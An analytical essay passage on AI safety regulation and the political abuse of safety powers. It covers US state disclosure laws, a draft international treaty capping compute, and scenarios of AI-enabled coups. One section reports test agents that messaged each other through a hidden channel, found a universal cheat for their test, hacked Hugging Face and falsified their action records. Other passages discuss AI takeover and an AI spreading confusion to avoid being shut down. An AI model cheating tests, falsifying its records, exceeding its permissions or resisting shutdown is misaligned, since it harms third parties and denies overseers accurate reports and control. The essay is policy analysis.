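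Getting the company's internal documents would be harder. None of the laws gives the attorney general a broad power to demand files, and companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. But companies have to keep the full versions for five years, so he would know what to ask for if he used the subpoena powers his office already has. New York's first bill would have given him the unredacted safety plans directly, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the final law, companies report to the financial services department instead, which may pass the reports on. That department can also add reporting requirements that it decides would "facilitate safety and transparency". Of the powers in the three laws, this is probably the easiest to use beyond its intended purpose.

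New York and Illinois also have a provision that looks a little like licensing. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and neither law lists any ground for rejecting it. A hostile office could keep calling the statement incomplete, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, imposed after a hearing. That adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

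The larger fines could add up, because the laws don't explain how to count violations. If an attorney general proved 50 violations, the maximum total fine would be $50 million in California and $148 million in New York. In Illinois, the fines go into a fund connected to the attorney general's office, which gives the office a small financial reason to sue.

Companies' main protection under a disclosure law is that they can keep selling while a case goes on. The official has to prove a violation in court before collecting a fine, so delays mainly hurt the official. By contrast, the federal directive of June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 offline for 18 days before any judge had considered the directive, and ABC needed almost seven months to halt the early review of its licences.

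A disclosure law can still put pressure on speech if it makes companies report on politically contested subjects. In 2022 California passed a law that made large social media companies report how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation. Elon Musk's company X challenged it, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment. AI developers' reports about bioweapons and cyberattacks are much less political. But the state keeps incident reports confidential and publishes only anonymous totals, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if officials pursued some companies and spared others.

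### Eleven months of experience

SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and the other two laws have not yet taken effect. Nobody appears to have brought a case for penalties under SB 53, and there is no known example of anyone using the law for political ends.

SB 53 came closest to being tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A reportable incident generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to stretch the law could have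 tried to use that exception. Wiener responded to the episode by saying Newsom should have signed the stricter bill.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has used laws older than SB 53 against OpenAI. He opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). On November 16 he sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and called the company a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI,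 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), remedies that SB 53's penalty section does not offer.

OpenAI says the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic's models have also taken unauthorized actions. But OpenAI's agents broke into another company, which is a good enough reason to sue OpenAI first. Florida's Republican attorney general also sued OpenAI in June over harm to consumers, so hostility to the company is not confined to one party. The charge of favouritism would be more convincing if Bonta ignored a comparable break-in by a rival's model.

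People worried about political abuse have more reason to fear the terms "unfair" and "nuisance", which are much vaguer than "catastrophic risk" and which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could already invoke before the state had any AI safety law. New York's attorney general has also long been able to ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. Letitia James used that power to sue Donald Trump's company in 2022, after campaigning on a promise to investigate him.

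Eleven months is still a short record. The radio commission first refused a licence over broadcast content three years after Congress created it, and Nixon's threat against the Washington Post came more than four decades after that.

### Will disclosure stay disclosure?

Critics who expect disclosure laws to lead to stricter regulation can already cite some steps in that direction. Illinois added audits less than a year after California passed SB 53. Around the start of December 2026, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and co-authors (2026) write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They see it as a way to collect evidence for later policy and expect many governments to want assurance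 about testing before allowing a model's release.

This resembles Volokh's example of the street cameras, where the first step makes the next one cheaper. But the reports could also show a legislature that stricter rules are unnecessary. Even the free-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. So far, states have moved away from stricter rules as well as toward them. California and New York each considered a ban on risky releases and then dropped it.

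Another danger is that regulators who share friends and future employers with AI companies may be slow to enforce the rules. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since moved to the California agency that receives the incident reports, another writer has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field and don't prove that anyone was biased.

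### Montana's right to compute

Montana has instead restricted the regulators. In April 2025 it became the first state with a "right to compute" law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects people's ability to own and use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. The term covers hardware, software, algorithms, machine learning and cryptography, so the law would have protected Zimmermann's PGP against a state ban.

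In Montana, if a state or local restriction infringes on the rights to property and free expression, the government must show that the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The interest must be of the highest order and one that no milder measure could achieve. American courts use a similar test, called strict scrutiny, for laws that restrict speech because of its content, and governments usually fail it. A licensing requirement for AI models would have to pass Montana's test. A duty to publish a safety plan might not trigger it, because the company could go on using its computers as before.

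The act still leaves room for regulation. Its open-ended list of compelling interests includes action against fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. It also requires anyone who uses AI to make important decisions in controlling critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to write a risk management policy. An earlier draft by the Montana Legislature required the ability to disable such a system, which would have protected people better in an emergency.

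Some critics think the act is too weak because, as the compliance firm Captain Compliance notes, the state could still require websites to check users' ages if it met the test. People worried about AI think the act is too strong. It is hard to demonstrate that a rule is necessary to prevent a disaster that has never happened, so the test may delay action until after the first one. Because the act protects use "for lawful purposes", a legislature could ban a particular use and then argue that the act no longer protects it. A later legislature could also repeal the act.

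The act's biggest limitation for critics of the federal government is that it binds only Montana's state and local authorities and does not change federal law, so it could not have prevented the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic or the order against Fable 5. Other states may still pass similar laws, because the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has adopted a version for them to copy.

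## Worldwide limits on computing power and the size of the danger

Montana's law protects people's freedom to use computers as they like. At the other end of the debate, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes to stop everyone in the world from training AI models as large as today's best. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published this draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would require far more power than the American disclosure laws do, and MIRI justifies that power by a far larger danger. Whether the treaty is a good idea therefore depends heavily on how dangerous AI is.

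### What the draft treaty would do

The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict how much training would produce such a system, so the treaty limits computation instead, measured in arithmetic operations:

- Up to 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must show its code and data to inspectors, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese officials on site.
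- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

People could keep using existing models, but many of them are above the size at which the ban would start. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The American state laws apply only above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the ban's threshold.

To enforce the limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares it to one at a well-funded university lab. Running at full speed, it would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone who hid a cluster just under the limit could therefore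 break the ban only slowly.

Inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor the declared facilities continuously. Owners would need approval to move chips, and would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. A technical body would run the system under a council made up at first of the United States and China. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits or widen the list of forbidden research immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

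Countries would normally try sanctions and visa bans against violators first. As a last resort, a country could sabotage or bomb a data centre if it had credible evidence that someone there was trying to build superintelligence. It would have to explain the attack publicly and stop once the threat was gone. The draft forbids using such attacks as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government, and the council would review each one. But the council acts only by consensus, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Other countries could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence.

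### Limits on research

The draft would also ban people from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing some kinds of AI research. These include work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Each country would punish violators. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. A footnote suggests that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

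MIRI cites as precedents the rule that nuclear data is "born secret" and the old munitions controls on encryption. It says precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures work. The caveat is necessary, given how the Progressive case and the encryption controls ended.

MIRI has a serious reason for restricting research, though. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after four years the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about a fifth of one chip to give the same protection. MIRI compares that to the power of an ordinary home computer. The state would then have to monitor people's homes, which MIRI doubts is possible and calls "certainly not morally desirable". It would rather restrict AI researchers, who are a small profession. It estimates that the leading AI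 companies employ about 5,000 technical staff.

Howard predicted in 2023 that controls on AI models would eventually reach personal computers. The draft treaty shares much of his reasoning and tries to prevent that outcome by freezing the research. But if some research continued despite the freeze, officials would have to choose between letting the treaty fail and monitoring home computers.

### MIRI's answer to the charge of tyranny

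MIRI admits that governments could misuse the treaty's central facilities, its monitoring of training and its tracking of researchers. It mainly argues that the present path is worse, because a private company, perhaps working with a government, would probably build the first superintelligence, and "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it. If the superintelligence obeyed them, they could become more powerful than any government and make their rule permanent. MIRI also notes that governments already conduct surveillance and inspect nuclear sites, and it proposes narrow powers, transparency and shared international control to prevent abuse.

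Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, answer the same charge in "Isn't this handing too much power to governments?", a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that the ban would apply to governments too, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They add that a ban need not be invasive if it comes soon, while advanced AI still takes huge numbers of specialized chips.

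The ban applies to governments, which is an important difference from the future Howard fears, where a few insiders hold the most powerful models. But officials would still control the large clusters that run existing models, and this would give them great power if AI does as much of the world's work as Patel expects. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because AI chips have far more users and uses than uranium.

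The draft's safeguards mostly protect governments from each other. The draft promises whistleblowers asylum, but a researcher whom officials wrongly accused of forbidden work would have to rely on their own country's courts, which offer much better protection in the United States than in China.

MIRI's main answer works only if superintelligence is coming fairly soon. If AI is an ordinary technology, it will not soon give a handful of people unrivalled power, so the treaty would create a risk of tyranny without preventing a larger one.

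### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes a more general case for preventive control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atom bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, governments might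 have banned glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people for possessing them, and some cities would still have been destroyed.

Bostrom then supposes that such a technology may lie ahead. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group, the world has no dependable way to solve its gravest common problems, and a few people would destroy civilization even if it greatly harmed them too. If one person in ten million were like that, there would be about 800 of them. Bostrom thinks a black ball would make devastation extremely likely under these conditions. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

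He concludes that general protection against such inventions would take "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some cases would have to be in place before the invention exists. Later in the paper, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. He expects that even people who distrust state surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

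But Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, and recognizes that a despot could use the same system to stay in power. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes him as saying that his argument gives only a "pro tanto reason" for stronger surveillance, one that other reasons may outweigh. A forum essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue unchecked. The first objection is weak if one person could cause the catastrophe, but much stronger if it would take a skilled team whose members might talk.

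Bostrom also describes narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for it. This controls a few suppliers and leaves most people alone. MIRI's limits on chips follow the same approach, and its supporters can argue that watching a few data centres now may avoid having to watch everyone later. That argument is good if a black ball is likely, but otherwise the surveillance might do more harm than any of the technologies.

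### Caplan on permanent totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan drew nearly the opposite conclusion in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book that Bostrom co-edited. He asked why the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. In excerpts in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he argued that a totalitarian state survives only if each generation of leaders finds committed successors. As long as freer countries exist, it has to expose those successors to outside ideas or fall behind its rivals.

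A world government would have no rivals to keep up with. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, adds that its subjects would have no freer country to show them a better way to live. *Stable totalitarianism* notes that most totalitarian regimes have lasted only a few decades, but that record gives little reassurance about one without competitors. Caplan therefore worried that "overblown doomsday worries" would become the excuse for a world government. He thought history showed that doing nothing about a problem is often better than people expect.

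But his estimate of the danger was modest. Econlib (2008) quotes him as giving a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. If the risk is spread evenly, that is about half a percent per century. He wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and that he had never lost sleep over totalitarianism growing out of campaigns against other risks. The Volokh Conspiracy's post puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two far below 50 percent, even if a world government already exists.

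Caplan's mechanism only partly fits MIRI's treaty. The United States and China would remain separate and suspicious of each other, and people could still compare them. But the two governments would act together against outsiders, and a treaty with no end date would give them a lasting reason to do so.

Caplan also warned about any technology that helps a regime solve its succession problem. Advanced AI might do that, because a regime with a loyal AI police force would not need a new generation of believers. His argument is therefore also a reason to worry about leaving superintelligence to whoever builds it first.

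### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Enforcing a delay in AI development might cause political harm, which people who want to slow AI down sometimes leave out when they weigh a huge risk against a short delay. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes a global pause partly on the grounds that enforcing it would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny".

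Suppose, for illustration, that a strict worldwide regime removes 60 percent of the danger of an AI catastrophe but adds a 3 percent chance of permanent tyranny, and that both outcomes are equally bad. The regime is then worthwhile only if the danger starts above 5 percent. If it starts at 10 percent, the regime cuts it to 4 percent, for a net gain of 3 percentage points after counting the added chance of tyranny. If it starts at 1 percent, the regime cuts it to only 0.4 percent, for a net loss of 2.4 points.

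A milder law, such as a duty to disclose safety tests, might remove only 20 percent of the danger but add just 0.1 points of tyranny risk:

| Danger without rules | Strict regime: net gain in points | Mild law: net gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3.0 | +1.9 |
| 5% | 0 | +0.9 |
| 1% | −2.4 | +0.1 |

With these numbers, two people whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold would both support the mild law and disagree only about the strict regime.

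The result also depends on how bad each outcome is. Some critics think permanent tyranny could be worse than no future at all, because it might involve immense suffering. If tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe, the strict regime breaks even only when the initial risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. If the catastrophe is extinction and someone considers that twice as bad as tyranny, the regime is worthwhile when the initial risk is above 2.5 percent.

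Whether people can undo the tyranny matters for the same reason. If there is an even chance that it ends after some decades, and a temporary tyranny is a tenth as bad as a permanent one, the break-even point falls from 5 percent to about 2.8 percent. Judge Warren assumed in the Progressive case that people can undo a loss of freedom, but Caplan's chapter explains why a worldwide dictatorship might be an exception.

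Two of the invented inputs are especially doubtful. The 3 percent would probably be higher if the government that ran the regime were already weakening its courts and elections. The 60 percent may be too high, because *AI pause will likely backfire* also doubts that a global pause would achieve its goals. If the regime reduced the danger only from 10 to 9 percent, it would do more harm than good. On the other side, MIRI would add the risk of tyranny under whoever controls superintelligence. If that risk were 2 percent and the regime removed 60 percent of it too, the regime's benefit would rise by 1.2 points. That still would not justify the regime if the danger of catastrophe were only 1 percent.

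### Harm that AI agents have already caused

The evidence about the danger includes harm that has happened, forecasts of much worse harm, and arguments that AI could cause human extinction. The best-documented case of harm is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws on six days at OpenAI's offices, more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning.

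OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, agents discovered that they could exchange messages through a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 of them used the resulting message board. They assigned each other work, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful for the group. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours.

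The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained their answers. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked.

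The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. That is worrying because people use such records to supervise AI. The attack wound down the day after it began, once many of the agents' runs had ended, so it is hard to know how far they would have gone.

METR had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, though it says they are often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes otherwise. The Decoder reports that METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

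This is strong evidence that advanced AI agents can cooperate against their developers' wishes without anyone telling them to. It is much weaker evidence that they would try to take over the world, since these agents were trying to get a passing score. Still, an agent with a narrow aim can do a lot of damage if it ignores everything else.

### Forecasts of an AI takeover

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto. He began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He means a world in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions, and a person could no more stop them than stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

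Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His figure for three years is near 50 percent if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). In an interview, he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The one-year figures describe different events, because AI could have that ability and not use it. Together, they suggest that if AI did become that powerful, a takeover would quickly follow in roughly three out of ten cases.

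Others share Christiano's concern. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it. In a 2023 survey cited by MIRI, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower, although the survey is now old.

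These forecasts are expert judgments, with no record of past AI takeovers to check them against, but a government can't wait for such a record. If Christiano's 10 percent is even roughly right, the danger over a few years is well above the break-even point in the invented example. He told Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, but he does not conclude that the world needs MIRI's treaty.

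*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as warning that if a government tried to shut down a dangerous AI, the AI could spread confusion about what was happening. Ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI or a government or company that was abusing it. A government could exploit the same confusion by inventing an AI emergency to seize power. Independent investigators with access to the evidence would help in both situations, and METR's work at OpenAI is a small example.

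### Extinction, and AI as a normal technology

Nobody has observed anything close to AI causing human extinction, so the case for that danger rests on argument. MIRI notes that developers train AI models without being able to read or directly set their goals. It expects a superhuman system with the wrong goals to eliminate people because they are a threat, or to destroy what they need to survive as a side effect. The incidents of 2026 support the claim that training does not reliably produce obedient agents. They are much weaker evidence that a stronger system would try, and be able, to kill everyone.

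MIRI's treaty paper argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the treaty, but Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the idea that superintelligence offers great wealth at a 5 percent risk, and they call building it "global suicide". Someone who accepts that view will find almost any political risk worth taking, but if the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the details of the treaty still matter a great deal.

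The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case on the other side in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to change the world over decades, because organizations need time to adapt and are especially cautious where mistakes can kill. Unlike Mueller's, their argument does not depend on general intelligence being an illusion. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a very capable system can do great harm only if people let it act without effective limits, and that engineers have many ways to restrict and monitor a machine without understanding its goals. They would therefore rather make society more resilient than restrict who can have powerful AI. They think such restrictions would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

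The Hugging Face incident partly supports them. OpenAI's agents could communicate because of an ordinary security weakness, which engineers know how to fix. But nobody had given the agents permission to attack another company, so their capability gave them power without any organization deciding to trust them. They were also still being tested, and slow adoption of AI by hospitals or banks offers no protection at that stage. The test took place at one of the companies that should have been best able to contain them.

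Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. The two sides agreed that if systems that could do nearly everything people do arrived and came into use in the next few years, AI would not remain a normal technology. They disagreed about how likely that was, but both supported more transparency and reporting by AI companies.

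## What the cases share and where they differ

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still compare what governments have done with safety powers. The table covers four cases from older regulation and five from AI policy.

| Case | Danger | Terms | Who decided | Criteria public? | Chokepoint | Court review | Targets | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German weapons registers | real: street fighting | vague: "public security" | police | only in general terms | none | little after 1933 | Jews, political opponents | not under Nazi rule |
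| US broadcasting licences | real: interference | vague: "public interest" | FCC | yes, but open to interpretation | frequencies | yes, often late | preachers, the Washington Post's owner, ABC | partly |
| Nuclear secrecy | real and severe | broad but fairly clear | energy officials | yes | nuclear material | yes | a magazine, plant workers, protesters | partly: the article appeared, the law remains |
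| Encryption controls | real, partly overstated | vague: "national interest" | State, then Commerce | partly | large exporters | barred at first | software firms, researchers | mostly, in 2000 |
| Content rules in China and India | partly real: fraud, deepfakes | vague: "national image", "unreliable" | internet regulators | China partly, India no | public AI services | China little, India none in time | critics, AI companies | China no, India in two weeks |
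| Pentagon designation | disputed | one law narrower than the other | secretary of war | yes, in statute | military contracts | yes, courts split | Anthropic | one of two designations |
| Fable 5 and federal review | real, size disputed | vague: "national security risk" | several agencies | no | release of new models | none so far | Anthropic, OpenAI | ban lifted, review remains |
| State disclosure laws | real, worst cases unproven | fairly narrow | attorneys general, state agencies | yes | none | before any fine | none known | no need so far |
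| Draft treaty on computing power | disputed: extinction | mostly numerical | the US and China at first | yes | AI chips | national courts | developers, researchers | untested |

### What accompanies misuse

Nearly every power in the table addressed a real problem, and officials still misused several of them. The critics' first premise, that AI is not dangerous enough, is therefore relevant to whether a power is worth having but is a poor guide to whether someone will abuse it.

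Vague terms are a better warning sign, although most of the cases have them. In the worst episodes, an official could also single out one person or company and cause a loss before a court heard the case. This happened to the laundry owners in San Francisco, the Jews whom the Berlin police disarmed, and Anthropic. A chokepoint makes the loss larger, because a broadcaster without a frequency has no other way to broadcast. State disclosure laws create no chokepoint, and under them an attorney general has to win in court before collecting a fine.

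Governments retreated fastest when many people noticed the loss at once. India dropped its permission requirement after two weeks, and Fable 5 was back in less than three. The encryption controls lasted far longer, perhaps partly because few customers missed a product they had never been able to buy. Concessions can also outlast a retreat. Anthropic had already promised officials earlier access to its models when Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

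Nine cases are too few to say which feature matters most, especially since the features tend to occur together. The disputes over ABC, the Pentagon contract and Fable 5 also took place under one administration, so they may reflect the officeholders as much as the laws. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) also treats officeholders as important. After the midterm elections of November 2026, it advised AI companies to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general.

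### Where intent explains more than incentives

The Nazi police wanted to disarm Jews, and China's government wanted chatbots to follow its political line. These aims explain both cases without a theory of blame-averse officials. The early review of ABC's licences also looks deliberate, because it came a day after the president demanded Kimmel's removal.

The Pentagon dispute has elements of both. On January 9, 2026, weeks before the designation, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The demand was therefore general policy, and any large customer might prefer a product without restrictions. The punishment is harder to explain this way. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's order, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The only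 factor unique to the company was "trust", and Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of it. The D.C. Circuit accepted a more innocent explanation for the other designation.

Incentives explain more about the encryption case, where intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading messages, and probably about the Fable 5 case, where officials had reason to fear blame for a cyberattack. A ban on political retaliation would have done little in either case, because officials could sincerely believe they were protecting the country.

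### The safety rules that nobody remembers

People remember safety powers that were abused more readily than those that weren't, so a list of famous cases exaggerates how common abuse is. Suppose a country has 1,000 safety powers and officials abuse 20 of them, or 2 percent. If people remember half of the abused powers but only 1 percent of the others, they will remember about ten of each, and abuses will make up about half of the cases they remember.

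Aviation, car, food and medicine safety are a useful correction. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes the agencies for aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models for approving AI, and argues that their procedures would protect developers. These fields involve a huge number of routine decisions about brakes, engines, hygiene and side effects, and few people can name one that helped a government silence its opponents. There seems to be no systematic count, but it is not hard to find exceptions:

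- In 2014, American aviation officials restricted flights over Ferguson, Missouri, during protests against a police shooting. The Associated Press later obtained recordings in which an aviation official said the police had admitted they wanted to keep the media out.
- In 2021, Belarus used a false bomb threat to make a Ryanair flight land in Minsk, where police arrested the journalist Roman Protasevich.
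- Police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Martin Luther King Jr. in 1956, during the bus boycott, for driving 30 miles per hour in a 25 zone.
- Russia's consumer safety agency closed several McDonald's restaurants in 2014, citing hygiene, during a dispute with the West over Ukraine.
- In 2011, the American health secretary overruled the FDA and kept an age limit on an emergency contraceptive. A judge later called the decision politically motivated.

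The contraceptive decision was political, but it did not punish or silence anyone. The other exceptions mostly involve on-the-spot decisions about one person, place or company, and hardly any involve the technical standards. The design of the rules may also help. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting the safety standards and sell them without prior approval, so officials have little to withhold.

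How far this record applies to AI depends on what a regulator would test. Testing whether a model gives useful instructions for making nerve gas is much like testing an engine, but testing whether it is too persuasive is closer to regulating broadcasters, because the product is speech. The record may also miss some abuses, because a company that quietly drops a product after a phone call from an official leaves little evidence for historians.

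### How power could concentrate without regulation

Weak rules have political risks of their own. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a country. People who attempted coups in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of these people could refuse. If AI does their work, the plotters need far fewer helpers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this might happen:

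1. A leader replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are openly loyal to him instead of to the law.
2. Someone gives AI systems a secret loyalty during training. These systems then help to build their successors and pass the loyalty on.
3. A few people get exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

Coup plotters could be heads of state, military officers or AI company executives. Proposed remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties and making sure no single person controls access to the best models.

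Other writers support parts of this account. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government today cannot antagonize its police and soldiers too much, because they might let others overthrow it. Automated forces would weaken that check, and better surveillance could stop protests before they put pressure on the government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines a company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted access to an unreleased model and gradually uses it to gain power.

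Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. But exclusive access already exists in a milder form, since Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations and developers routinely use new models internally before releasing them. The three state laws address a small part of this problem by requiring confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

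Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, gave a more general reason in 2023 to expect central control. Developers can choose all of an AI system's inputs, decide exactly what to reward during training and alter its internal workings directly. No government or employer can do this to people. Spending $50 million to control one person perfectly would be a poor investment, but spending it to control an AI system would pay off because the developer can copy the result. Rich organizations also have an advantage in training the best models. Together, these advantages would let governments and companies use their money to produce intelligent systems that are loyal to them.

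Running a model costs far less than training it, which works against this because a skill that once belonged to a few experts can become cheap for everyone. The attack on Hugging Face also casts some doubt on Pope's view that developers will find AI easy to control. But imperfectly obedient systems could still help whoever owns the most of them.

Pope takes no overall position on whether regulation is good or bad. Pausing all the leading developers would let others catch up, while pausing only half of them would help the rest pull further ahead. He thinks an approval panel with broad discretion would be very dangerous because political factions would compete to control it. He would let such a panel judge only narrowly defined safety concerns, using the most objective measures available.

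### Amodei's balance

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI will become too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He has an obvious interest, though his proposals would restrict his own company too. He wants independent testing of large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or withdraw a model, but only because of those risks and with protection against political favouritism.

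Amodei also wants limits on the state. He notes that trained soldiers may object to an unlawful order, while an army of drones might carry it out. He suggests that courts or a legal review panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that governments should never use fully autonomous weapons against people at home. In his view, police should not be able to get around privacy protections by buying personal data from companies, and anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulator's order, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

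He cites the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state, as a historical warning about companies. He mentions Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one safeguard, but says the industry needs to go further. A structure a company designs for itself is weaker evidence of accountability than a rule it cannot change.

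### Replies from people who distrust the state more

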